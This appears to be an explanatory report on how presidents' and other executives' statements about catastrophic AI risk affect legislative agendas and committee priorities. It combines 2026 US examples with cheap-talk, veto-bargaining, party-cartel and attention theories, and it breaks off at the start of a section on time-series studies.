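# How executive statements on AI risk affect legislative agendas and committee priorities

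## Executive statements, legislative agendas and catastrophic AI risk

Presidents, prime ministers, ministers and their advisers often say in public how dangerous they think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some warn of disaster, while others say that the danger is small or that economic growth and competition with China matter more. It is hard to establish whether these statements change which AI questions legislatures debate, investigate and legislate on, partly because the same events tend to influence both the executive and the legislature.

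On the morning of Monday 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day John Thune, who leads Trump's party in the Senate, told reporters that "Congress has a job to do". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he hoped to reintroduce a bill with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require companies building the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight.

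Senate leader Thune had talked to Klobuchar about the bill on Saturday night, so Trump's Monday post cannot have prompted their conversation, though Thune might at first seem to have ignored the president. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of keeping the chamber in session to work on AI. It is unclear whether this had anything to do with Trump.

### Terms

An executive statement is a position that a head of government, a minister, a senior adviser or the executive as a body takes in public, anywhere from a passing remark to a formal legislative proposal. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties, large-scale breakdown or loss of human control, through human misuse or the system's own actions. This definition excludes job losses, deepfakes and electricity bills, which take up much of the time legislatures spend on AI. A downplaying statement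 is an executive statement that catastrophic risk is unlikely, already manageable or less urgent than other aims. The label applies whether or not the speaker is right. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

USAFacts' *Legislative agenda definition* describes a legislative agenda as the priorities, proposals or bills that lawmakers and their leaders plan to consider in a session. Because plans are difficult to observe from outside, it is more useful to define the agenda by behaviour, as the issues to which a legislature gives its limited time, as seen in speeches, hearings, bills and votes. Committee priorities are, more narrowly, the subjects on which a committee and its chair choose to hold hearings, open inquiries or advance bills.

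### What a statement commits the speaker to

Executive statements differ a good deal in how hard they are to walk back. From the least binding to the most, using American examples:

1. A remark, such as Trump's post or an answer to reporters. The speaker can drop it the next day at little cost.
2. A speech, which sets a direction but usually names no bill. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" would harm the industry, as the lobbying firm BGR recounts.
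3. Testimony to a committee. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy for the president, clears agency testimony and draft bills before they go to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2016). A witness with a cleared text therefore speaks for the administration and not just for one agency.
4. A legislative framework, in which the executive asks for laws. The White House published one on AI on 20 March 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts it with earlier White House documents that had set out strategy without explicitly calling on Congress to act. One of its requests was preemption, meaning that a federal law would displace state laws on the same subject.
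5. A formal statement on a bill, or Statement of Administration Policy. The Office of Management and Budget issues these in writing, with gradations from strong support to strong opposition, and often singles out particular sections.
6. A veto threat, usually inside a formal statement. It comes in two strengths: the president would veto the bill, or his advisers would recommend that he do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* takes the weaker wording as a possible sign of willingness to bargain. Spoken threats are less formal still. A Greek news report, myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*, has Trump promising to veto whatever bills a Democratic Congress sends him from 2027, which commits him to nothing on any particular one.
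7. An executive order, with which the president acts instead of asking. Under Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 the attorney general had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws lost access to some federal broadband money. An order is still not a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows one privacy group's argument that a president cannot override state law this way.

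The ranking is by commitment, and influence may not follow the same order. The administration releases formal statements when a bill reaches the House Rules Committee or the floor of either chamber, and by then a committee has usually decided what to do with it. The White House's running list of *Statements of Administration Policy* is consistent with this. Going by titles alone, no entry from late March 2025 to the end of September 2026 concerns a bill on frontier model safety, though one deals with the Ratepayer Protection Act, on who pays for data centres' electricity. A bill that never leaves committee gives the White House no occasion to issue a statement, so the gap is not evidence that it tolerates safety bills. If the executive does shape what committees take up, it must mostly do so through the less binding forms or in private.

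Veto threats also depend heavily on who controls Congress. Excluding spending bills, George W. Bush's administration made seven veto threats in its formal statements during the Congress of 2005–06, when Republicans held both chambers, and 107 during the next, after Democrats had won both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Written veto threats against AI bills may well become common after that, even if Trump's views stay the same.

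### Three claims that sound alike

Dismissive statements can rest on different grounds, the bluntest being that the risk is small. In his posts of 14 September, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, Trump called warnings about AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX".

Vance took a different position when he spoke to reporters that day. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he said there are "obviously risks", but that companies begging the government to regulate them struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

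A speaker can also put another goal first without taking a view of the danger. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy H.R. 8800* (2026) objects to a section of the annual defence bill that would have required metrics for things like the degree of "human involvement" in autonomous weapons. It argues that such metrics are difficult to define and that the section would discourage innovation and slow the fielding of new capabilities.

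Politicians often make these three claims together. On the day of his "HOAX" post, Trump also wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and warned against killing "the Golden Goose".

These positions give legislators different reasons to act or not to act. A committee chair who thinks the risk is a hoax has no reason to hold a hearing on it. A chair who accepts the risk but distrusts regulation might hold several hearings and support research funding or voluntary standards. A chair who puts the race with China first may advance a lot of legislation on chips and power supply. Vance's remark is a borderline case of downplaying because he conceded the risk but did not say how urgent he thought it was.

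### Where influence could show

Any effect of executive statements has to appear somewhere on the path from members' speeches through committee hearings, bills, committee votes and floor votes to law. The early steps take little effort. USAFacts notes that Congress receives far more proposals than it can act on, so introducing a bill is weak evidence that Congress as a body cares about its subject.

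In the second half of 2026, AI issues were at every stage of this path. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was calling for slower development. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, wanted an immediate hearing with AI executives. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced three bills to curb China's access to AI chips, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permitting and data-centre electricity costs, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 3 December Trump signed a permitting law requiring new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply,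 according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

The AI measure that advanced furthest was a law about electricity bills. Someone who simply counted "AI legislation" would record it as a success for AI on the agenda but learn nothing about catastrophic risk.

An executive can raise an issue, keep it off the agenda or change how legislators define it. Raising an issue is the easiest of these to see. When the March 2026 framework came out, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Republicans as looking to the White House for direction on AI.

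The clearest example of an executive statement keeping an issue off the agenda comes from a state. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Unlike this letter, much suppression leaves no record, because a hearing that nobody schedules has no transcript.

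Executive statements can also steer Congress away from catastrophic risk more subtly, by redefining which AI issues need attention. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, summed up the March framework as "the four C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. The list omits catastrophic risk, so a member of Congress could follow it closely and legislate on AI all year without addressing that risk.

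### Who controls the agenda

In the US Congress, most bills must pass through a committee before they reach the floor, and committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and markups (sessions where the committee amends a bill and votes on it). The Speaker and the Rules Committee then largely decide what the House votes on, while the majority leader manages the Senate's schedule. Chairs and party leaders can therefore keep a proposal from being considered, a power called gatekeeping. Rosen asked Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, for the hearing, and the decision to hold it was his.

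Cruz's committee and its House counterpart, Energy and Commerce, have the main claim on any general AI bill, but many other committees also work on AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles chip exports. The armed services committees write the annual defence bill, to which members add many AI provisions because Congress treats it as must-pass. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled a December 2026 hearing on the chip maker Nvidia. BGR's October 2025 survey found almost every committee holding hearings and introducing bills on AI.

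A chair who accepts the president's view can therefore stall a frontier safety bill in his own committee, but he cannot keep the rest of Congress from taking up the subject. Disputes over jurisdiction can also delay AI bills, whatever the president says. Lau and colleagues note that after the November elections, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

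Much of this separation disappears in a parliament whose government controls the timetable. Under the standing orders of the British House of Commons, government business takes precedence at most sittings. Ministers who consider an AI law premature can say so and then not introduce a bill. The absence of a bill is no evidence that their statement persuaded anyone, because the government that made the statement also sets the timetable. Commons select committees choose the subjects of their own inquiries, so they are a better place to look for an effect.

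The European Union goes further in one respect, because Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union lets the Parliament and the Council adopt legislation, with few exceptions, only on a proposal from the Commission, the Union's executive. The Parliament may request a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. A Commission announcement that it will not propose a law therefore usually prevents one from being adopted, unless the Commission changes its mind. Commissioners' statements have less influence once a proposal exists, because the Parliament and the Council can amend it.

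### Telling influence from coincidence

The statement and the legislative response may share a cause. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump's posts and Thune's remarks both came two days later, during the resulting row. Incidents and public opinion can also prompt both executive statements and legislative action. In one exit poll that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

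Lobbying and private pressure also make it hard to isolate the effect of executive statements on legislation. In November 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), White House officials were calling lawmakers to keep the GAIN AI Act, which would limit chip exports to China, out of the defence bill. Nvidia stood to gain from its exclusion. Someone relying only on the public record may credit speeches with the effect of private calls, or credit the White House with an outcome that a company was already seeking.

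Legislators also influence the executive. Cruz introduced his SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and six months later the White House used its framework to ask Congress for "regulatory sandboxes", which let developers experiment under relaxed rules. The day the framework appeared, a spokesman for the Energy and Commerce Committee told Axios he "wouldn't be surprised" if it matched what the committee's chair already believed. If a chair's bill later matches the framework, that alone is not enough to establish who influenced whom.

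Even veto threats, the most measurable statements on the list, run into this problem. Bush's formal statements contained 24 threats in the president's own name, excluding those on spending bills. In 16 of those cases, the bill never reached his desk. The threats may have stopped these bills, or most of the bills may have been likely to fail anyway. The Congressional Research Service cautions that its method makes the direct effect of any one threat difficult to determine. Formal models of bargaining between presidents and legislatures are meant to address this difficulty by deriving what each side should do if it anticipates the other.

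For individual cases, four checks help.

The easiest thing to check first is whether the legislature changed course after the statement or was already moving. This timing is enough to rule out Trump's post as the origin of the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but it cannot rule out anticipation, where legislators adjust to a position they expect the president to take.

Legislators also give their own reasons for their priorities, and a committee chair may cite the president, an incident or constituents. Politicians have motives to hide deference to the president and sometimes to advertise it, so a stated reason deserves more weight when giving it goes against the speaker's interests.

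The behaviour of dissenters in the president's party is harder to fake. A party cue is a position taken by a party's leader that other members or voters use to guide their own. If the cue is influencing members, they should move towards it, and those who refuse should have to explain themselves or suffer politically. Trump and leading congressional Republicans wanted the defence bill of late 2025 to preempt state AI laws, but members of both parties strongly resisted and negotiators left preemption out, MeriTalk reported. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, went on to beat a sitting senator of his own party in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House evidently did not ruin his political prospects, though the result of one primary depends on many things besides AI.

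The last question is what happened where no executive made such a statement. The comparison might be another country, another state, an earlier year or a different AI question before the same legislature. No comparison fully isolates the effect of a statement, since places and years differ in other ways too, but without one it is easy to overestimate the executive's influence. Many state bills pass one committee and then fail in the other chamber without any letter from Washington. The fate of HB 286 is evidence of White House influence only to the extent that the bill would otherwise have had a good chance of passing.

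## Theory: how words from the executive could change a legislature's agenda

Suppose a president calls warnings about AI a hoax, and a committee chair then shelves her bill on frontier developers. She may now think the danger is smaller, or she may think it just as large but expect a veto. She may want to spare her party a public quarrel with its own president, or she may have turned her attention to whatever he was talking about instead. Political scientists and economists have theories of all these reactions, and the theories lead to different predictions about which statements matter, to whom and for how long.

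Most of this work is about how a president gets Congress to take up an issue. Applying it to a president who wants Congress to leave an issue alone requires a few extra steps of reasoning, so the claims about AI below are inferences that go beyond the original theories.

### Changing what legislators believe

Officials often know more than legislators do about a technical risk, but they also have their own aims. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a message can convey. A better-informed sender observes some quantity, such as the size of a risk, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides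 the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.

A small example shows why the official's messages have to be coarse. Suppose the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chair wants a law exactly as strict as the risk is large, and the official wants one that is 0.1 less strict. If she took his figures at face value, he would understate every one, so she can't rely on exact figures. But he can still credibly tell her whether the risk is "low", meaning below 0.7, or "high", meaning above it. If he says "low", she chooses a strictness of 0.35, the middle of that range, and if he says "high", she chooses 0.85. When the risk is exactly 0.7, he wants a strictness of 0.6, which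 is halfway between her two choices, so he is equally happy with either word. He prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

An unbiased official with the same two words would switch at 0.5. The switching point rises by twice the bias, so it reaches 1 at a bias of 0.25. The official then says "low" whatever he knows, and the chair learns nothing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides have the same interests, but the message is uninformative if their interests are directly opposed.

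If there are only two possibilities, the effect on belief takes a line of arithmetic. Say that a chair gives 20% to the view that the risk warrants a law. An unbiased official warns with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her belief after a warning is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

After a reassurance it is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. Both messages move her a long way.

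An official known to favour industry might warn with probability 0.2 if the risk warrants a law and 0.05 if it doesn't. A warning from him raises her belief to 0.04 / 0.08, or 50%. Reassurance lowers it only to 0.16 / 0.92, about 17%, because he reassures 92% of the time and she already expected it.

This gives a way to test the belief explanation. If a legislature does much less about AI after reassurance from an official it thinks is biased, a change of belief is probably not the main reason. There are two exceptions. A chair who would act at 18% but not at 17% would be swayed by that small change, though few chairs are likely to be so close to their threshold. The more serious exception is that legislators may disagree about who is biased. If members of the president's party regard him as an honest judge, their belief drops to 3% while the opposition's hardly moves, and an observer would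 see a party split caused entirely by information. Telling the difference requires knowing what members thought of the speaker's motives beforehand.

By the same arithmetic, a warning from the pro-industry official moves belief by 30 percentage points, while a reassurance from him moves it by 3. Legislators who update in this way should therefore react far more to a deregulating president who starts to voice worry about AI than to one who keeps offering reassurance.

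Larocca (2006), in *The Presidential Agenda*, applied this kind of reasoning to presidents. He asked why Congress takes up a president's issues when the president can't introduce a bill without a member to sponsor it. He found two reasons, both about information. Presidents control what executive agencies tell Congress, and they can speak to voters more effectively than any member of Congress.

His example of agency expertise is a 1991 proposal by George H. W. Bush's administration to auction radio frequencies, which the government had been giving away by lottery. Few voters had heard of the idea, and the Democrats who ran Congress disliked it. The administration sent a detailed draft bill that drew on studies by an agency in the Commerce Department. The House Commerce Committee then considered auctions in hearings, and its Senate counterpart sent a bill that included them to the floor. John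 Dingell, who chaired the House committee, had earlier put a ban on auctions into his own bill. By the end of that Congress, he had come to accept auctions after seeing how much money they could raise.

In Larocca's model of draft bills, Congress has time for only one of two issues. The president learns from his agencies what a policy on his preferred issue would do and decides whether to send a draft. Congress then chooses between its own priority, whose results are uncertain, and the president's, whose results are less uncertain. Because Congress knows that the draft favors what the president wants, it listens only when the agencies know much more than it does or when the two sides want roughly the same thing. Larocca therefore expects draft bills to succeed on technical or uncontroversial issues. Congress may respond to a draft it distrusts by holding hearings to find out more, so more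 hearings don't necessarily indicate deference to the executive.

Frontier AI is technical, and a committee chair might get agency expertise on it from a draft bill or a witness with test results, but not from a president's post calling the danger a hoax. Bednar (2025) argues that as presidents tighten their control of an agency, it may struggle to hire experienced specialists, which would leave the president with less expertise to share with Congress.

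Larocca's main example of a president speaking to voters is Bill Clinton's appeal for his national health insurance plan. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll of June 1993, 9% of respondents named health care as the country's most important problem. Three days after Clinton's televised address to Congress that September, the figure was 16%, higher than for any other problem. Congress spent months on health care, but no health care bill reached a vote on final passage. The two polls were three months apart, so other factors may have contributed to the rise.

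Larocca's model of speeches has voters who can't yet judge a major policy when they vote in the midterm elections. The sequence is as follows:

1. The president learns which issue matters most to voters.
2. He asks Congress, in public, to act on it.
3. Congress either does so or keeps to its own priority.
4. Voters see which issue Congress chose and decide whether to re-elect its members.
5. Later they see the results and decide whether to re-elect the president.

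Members follow the president because voters may punish them at step 4 if they don't, and voters believe him because they can punish him at step 5 if the benefits he promised fail to arrive. A president's influence is therefore greatest in his first two years and fades as he has less to fear from the next election. Donald Trump can't stand for president again, so on this theory his speeches should do little to sway Congress by changing what voters think is important, though he may influence it in other ways.

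In this model, a president who downplays a risk would be telling voters that it is no more urgent than the issues they already care about. Members of Congress could then ignore the risk without fear of being blamed for it. But step 5 hardly works for catastrophic AI risk. Voters can notice that a promised benefit hasn't come, but they can't learn much from the absence of a catastrophe, because the danger may have been small all along, a law may have prevented it, or it may still be to come. Voters are therefore unlikely to be able to tell within a single term whether a president was right to warn them or to reassure them.

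Legislators have reason to discount official statements when lying has no consequences for the speaker, but those consequences vary. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places talk without consequences for lying at one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold information but can't lie, at the other, with many possibilities in between. An official who misleads a committee under oath takes a larger risk than one who misleads his followers online. Legislators can also consult other sources, but committees can't investigate everything, so what they hear from the executive may still decide where they start. Legislators do seem to respond to substance. In *Politics or Policy?*, Villalobos, Vaughn and Azari (2012) found that presidents' proposals did better when their messages highlighted the work of agency experts, while claims of an electoral mandate made no difference.

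### Changing what legislators expect to achieve

A president's statement can lead a committee chair to drop a bill without changing her view of AI, if it makes her think the president is less likely to sign. Suppose she values a law at 10, in arbitrary units, and trying to pass it would take staff time, favours and floor time that are worth 3 to her for other uses. Suppose also that Congress would not override a veto. If she puts the probability of a signature at 0.6, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. If the president then calls the danger a hoax and she lowers the probability to 0.2, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so she drops the bill.

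Without an override, she breaks even when the probability of a signature is 0.3. A statement that lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5 greatly reduces her expected gain but doesn't stop her, and a warning that raises it from 0.05 to 0.25 doesn't get her started. So even a sincere and well-publicised statement may have no visible effect. If the probability of a signature is 0.2, a one-in-eight chance of overriding a veto brings her back to break-even.

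Formal models of the veto explain where such probabilities come from. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) begins with a model in which each side knows what the other wants. Congress proposes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may try to override a veto. Each side prefers bills closer to its own ideal policy.

Suppose the strictness of federal AI law runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. Congress wants 7 and the president wants 2. He will sign anything up to 4, because 4 is as close to what he wants as no law is, so Congress passes 4. If the legislator whose vote would decide an override wants 3, that legislator will accept anything up to 6 for the same reason, and Congress can pass 6 even over a veto. But if both the president and that legislator want 0, no bill can become law, and Congress won't pass one if doing so takes any effort.

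The president vetoes nothing in these cases, but in each one he or the threat of his veto has moved the result away from 7. Cameron and McCarty draw the general lesson that we can't infer how much power the veto gives presidents from how often they use it. A president who never vetoes an AI bill may have had no influence on AI bills or may have prevented every one he disliked.

In this version the president's words have no effect either, because Congress already knows what he will accept. Larocca finds the same in a model where Congress chooses between two issues. Congress can work out from the president's preferences which bills he would sign, so it can ignore his messages. The veto only rules out some laws, and a president who can rule out one issue still can't choose which issue Congress takes up next.

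A president's statements can affect what Congress proposes when Congress is unsure what he will sign. *Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989) analyses a game in which the president, who can veto bills, speaks first and Congress then proposes one. In one kind of equilibrium, his statement reveals only whether he belongs to the more accommodating or the more hostile of two groups. Congress offers the first group its favourite bill and the second a compromise. A president who quite likes Congress's favourite bill has no reason to feign hostility, because he would get only the weaker compromise. Matthews finds that presidents veto only the compromise, because some in the hostile group are more hostile than Congress had guessed.

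A statement downplaying AI risk can work as a veto threat even if it never mentions a veto. If there is some law the president would prefer to none, the theory predicts that Congress will pass a weaker bill, and otherwise that it will pass nothing. These outcomes match the two purposes of veto threats that *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* distinguishes, getting a different bill and blocking one. On this reading, Vance's concession that there are risks would leave a committee chair more room to look for a compromise than Trump's "HOAX" did. A warning from the president should instead make Congress more willing to pass a bill and more ambitious about what it puts in it.

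In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann used 443 bargaining episodes from 1946 to 1992 to test whether presidents' threats work this way. They compared Matthews's model with a rival in which threats are commitments.

Bargaining power should also last longer than the influence of speeches. Cameron and McCarty describe Primo's result that, when everyone's preferences are known, Congress should offer the president the same bill whether it has one chance or can send bill after bill. This may mean that term limits don't weaken the veto much. If so, a president in his last term would lose his credibility with voters, on Larocca's account, but keep nearly all his power to discourage bills.

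One objection to the theory is that chairs care about more than passing laws. In the example, the chair loses 1 by pushing a doomed bill. If doing so also earns her credit worth 2 with voters or donors, she gains 1 overall and keeps going. An opposition chair might welcome a veto as something to campaign on. This objection limits the theory, which should hold best for chairs who want the law itself and for activities with no audience, such as negotiating text.

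The other, harder objection is that a chair may anticipate the president's position long before he states it. If his record, his donors or a conversation with his staff had already led her to put the probability of his signature at 0.2, his statement changes nothing, but he is still the reason there is no bill. Anyone comparing the committee's activity in the month before the statement and the month after would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that he had no influence.

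Anticipation is compatible with the theory, and Cameron and McCarty's basic model consists entirely of it. It is therefore a stronger objection to using statements to measure influence than to the claim that the influence exists. It also suggests that statements should matter when they surprise people, as with a new president's first remarks on AI or a sitting president's reversal. A president who has dismissed AI risk twenty times will probably change little by doing so again. This applies to the other mechanisms too, since a chair can anticipate a quarrel within her party as easily as a veto.

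### Protecting the party

Members of the president's party have reasons to support him that are unrelated to AI or the veto. They share a party label, so voters who think badly of the president may also think badly of them. Beckmann notes in *Pushing the Agenda* that this shared stake in the party's reputation may produce some team spirit, but that it often breaks down. Jimmy Carter, whose party held large majorities in both chambers, complained that he found no party loyalty at all on complicated or controversial issues.

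Even weak loyalty could help a president if a few people control what comes to a vote, because he doesn't need everyone's. Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, argue that the majority party in the House has worked like a cartel since 1890, controlling nearly every stage of the legislative process to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012), in a textbook chapter also called *Setting the Agenda*, summarise how members give the party this control by delegating special powers over the agenda to committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee. *Procedural Cartel Theory* (Cox and McCubbins, 2012), the chapter of their book on the theory, opens with a remark by Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker, that it isn't his job to expedite bills opposed by "the majority of his majority".

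The theory itself gives the president no role, but a presidential statement can matter if it changes what members of the majority want or makes them want to avoid a vote that would publicly divide them from the president. A small change can then have a large effect. In a House with 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, a frontier safety bill supported by 120 Republicans and 200 Democrats would have 320 votes and the backing of most of the majority party. If a Republican president then played down the risk and 15 Republicans changed sides, the bill would still have 305 votes, far more than the 218 it needs. But 115 of the 220 Republicans would now oppose it, and a Speaker who follows the Hastert rule wouldn't bring it up.

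A study of roll-call votes would find no presidential influence in this case because there was no vote, and a survey of members would show that the president had persuaded fewer than one in fourteen of his own party. This fits Beckmann's wider argument that presidents have most of their influence before votes are near, often without changing the preferences of the members with the deciding votes. He thinks the White House often does best by mobilising leading allies, deterring leading opponents and avoiding floor fights.

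Party leaders can't always keep a bill from reaching the floor. According to *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), committees owe their power to the rules on who proposes, amends and vetoes in what order, and the House has procedures intended to weaken their monopoly. One is the discharge petition, with which 218 members can force a bill out of committee. In the imaginary House above, the 200 Democrats would need only 18 of the 105 Republicans who still support the bill. But those 18 would have to sign against the wishes of their Speaker and their president, which is much more conspicuous than telling a colleague they support the bill.

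Keeping bills off the agenda also has drawbacks for the majority party. Cox and McCubbins (2012), in *The Costs of Agenda Control*, give the example of bills promoted by a president of the other party, which can put the House majority under intense public pressure. A warning from such a president could thus get a hearing for a bill the majority would rather ignore.

In general, though, the party mechanism should move the two parties in different directions. When the president warns about AI risk, his own party should make time for the subject, while the other party may start to see it as his cause and resist. When he dismisses the risk, his own party should shelve the subject, and the other party gains a reason to hold hearings on what he is neglecting. Under the belief and bargaining mechanisms, the opposition might do more after a dismissal only if it wanted a veto to campaign on or distrusted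 the president's claim enough to hold hearings.

Many political scientists doubt that party adds much. Beckmann describes the alternative, pivotal politics, in which a president's success depends on the positions of the decisive legislators, who are the median House member and the senator whose vote would end a filibuster, usually the sixtieth. Republicans in Congress may dislike AI regulation for the same reasons as a Republican president, and might have shelved the bill even if he had said nothing. The best reply is to compare members of different parties who held similar views before the statement. If only members of the president's party shift, shared ideology can't explain it. Even then, a researcher would have to rule out that they shifted because they trust him more, as in the example of the chair whose belief falls to 3%.

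### Competing for time

The theories so far assume that legislators weigh AI risk and then decide what to do about it, but they may often never do so. John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach Congress in the 1980s, thought that three things develop largely independently: people come to recognise a problem, specialists work out solutions, and political opportunities arise. An issue gets onto the agenda when the three meet, sometimes by luck and sometimes because someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur brings them together. As Larocca recounts, Kingdon offered this theory partly to explain why deregulation rose on the agenda despite entrenched opposition and a lack of broad public support.

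Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on the limits of human attention. In Jones's version, people can deal with roughly one issue at a time and have far more information than they can use. Their preferences on any given issue change slowly, but their attention can shift abruptly from one issue to another. A president may therefore be able to move an issue up or down the agenda without changing anyone's opinion about it. Competition for the public's attention is stiff. Larocca cites research finding that only about seven items at a time attract a significant share of answers to Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem. Carpenter (2025) reports, as a main conclusion of this literature, that the priorities of Congress match those of the public impressively well over time.

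*Channeling Information, Setting the Agenda* (Pump 2012) describes how a president gets Congress to act at the start of a recession. Legislators are reluctant to change course because floor time is scarce, other business is waiting, and nobody is yet sure that the economy is shrinking. The president has to use his better information to persuade them, and by the time he succeeds, the remedy may come too late. The existence of catastrophic AI risk is even more uncertain. If Pump's reasoning carries over, Congress does nothing by default, so a president who warns of the risk has to overcome that inaction, while one who plays it down encourages Congress to do what it would do anyway.

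If executive statements affect a legislature only by directing its attention, loudly denying an issue may not help a president who wants it to go away. A denial prompts journalists to ask about the issue and opponents to respond, so for a week or two it may take up more of the agenda than before. Talking about something else should work better, and David Sacks's "four C's" may have worked this way. On this account, hearings and bills on child safety or electricity prices would rise as those on catastrophic risk fall, with no change in members' views on either.

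The effect of a warning should be quick and short-lived unless something sustains it. In Kingdon's terms, a warning can draw attention to the problem, but a bill must also be ready and there must be a political opportunity to pass it. The same speech might therefore have no effect in a quiet month but lead to hearings just after a serious incident.

The House or the Senate can debate only one thing at a time, but its committees can hold hearings simultaneously. If other business is displacing catastrophic risk because time is scarce, this should therefore be more obvious on the floor than in committee.

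Larocca objects that in these theories entrepreneurs plan ahead and exploit opportunities while everyone else seems oddly short-sighted. If limits on attention are part of human nature, entrepreneurs should have them too. He prefers to treat everyone as a potential strategist, including voters, who in his view attend to an issue only if they trust the person raising it. His objection has some force, but agenda space would be scarce even if everyone were strategic. Larocca's own models assume that Congress can act on only one of two issues, because without that limit there would be no agenda to set. People may also fail to coordinate for reasons other than short-sightedness. Larocca cites Martha Feldman's interviews with government analysts who wanted to solve problems but whose agencies' procedures stopped them.

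The theory's flexibility is a worse problem, at least for anyone hoping to test it. Once an issue has reached the agenda, a researcher can nearly always say that a problem, a solution and an opportunity had come together. An informative prediction has to specify in advance what will displace what. Carpenter adds that a legislature's attention explains only part of policy in a country where agencies make much of it, because delegation takes decisions out of the legislature, where agendas are more open.

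### Where the predictions differ

More than one mechanism can operate in a single case, and the most discussed cases are often the least informative. If a president whose party controls Congress dismisses AI risk and Congress then does little, the reason could be that his party believed him, that its committee chairs feared a veto, or that its leaders wanted to avoid a split. These explanations are easier to tell apart under divided government. Suppose a Democratic Congress hears the same dismissal from Trump in 2027. If party rivalry matters most, it should take up the subject more eagerly. If fear of a veto matters most, it should write weaker bills or none. If the main mechanism is that legislators believe the president, it should carry on much as before, because most Democrats presumably already discount what he tells them.

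| Mechanism | After a warning | After a downplaying statement | Where the effect should be largest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' beliefs | More hearings and bills, especially if the speaker usually favours industry | Less activity if legislators trust the speaker; little change, or extra hearings to check, if they don't | Technical questions on which agencies know more than Congress | A sharp fall in activity after reassurance from a speaker whom legislators think biased |
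| Voters' priorities | Congress takes up the president's issue | Members can ignore the risk without fear of blame | A president's first two years | Equally strong effects in a president's last term |
| Bargaining | More bills, and stricter ones | Weaker bills, or none if the president prefers no law at all | Surprising statements, when an override is unlikely | Chairs who want the law press on although they now expect a veto |
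| Party | The president's party makes time for the subject; the opposition may resist | The president's party shelves the subject; the opposition may take it up | Chairs and leaders in the president's party | Members with similar prior views respond alike in both parties |
| Scarce attention | A quick rise in activity that soon fades | A brief rise if the denial makes news; a fall if the president promotes another issue | Floor time, and the weeks after an incident | Other AI issues take up more floor time and catastrophic risk loses none |

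## Statistical studies of presidents and Congress

Political scientists have tested some of these predictions by comparing how much a president says about an issue with how many hearings Congress then holds on it, over years or decades. Apart from Schiff's time-series study of messages about AI, this research covers other subjects, such as crime, health care and the economy. Like the theory, it is mostly about how issues get onto the agenda, not how they are kept off. It still gives a rough idea of how strongly Congress responds to presidents and when it ignores them.

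### How a time-series study works

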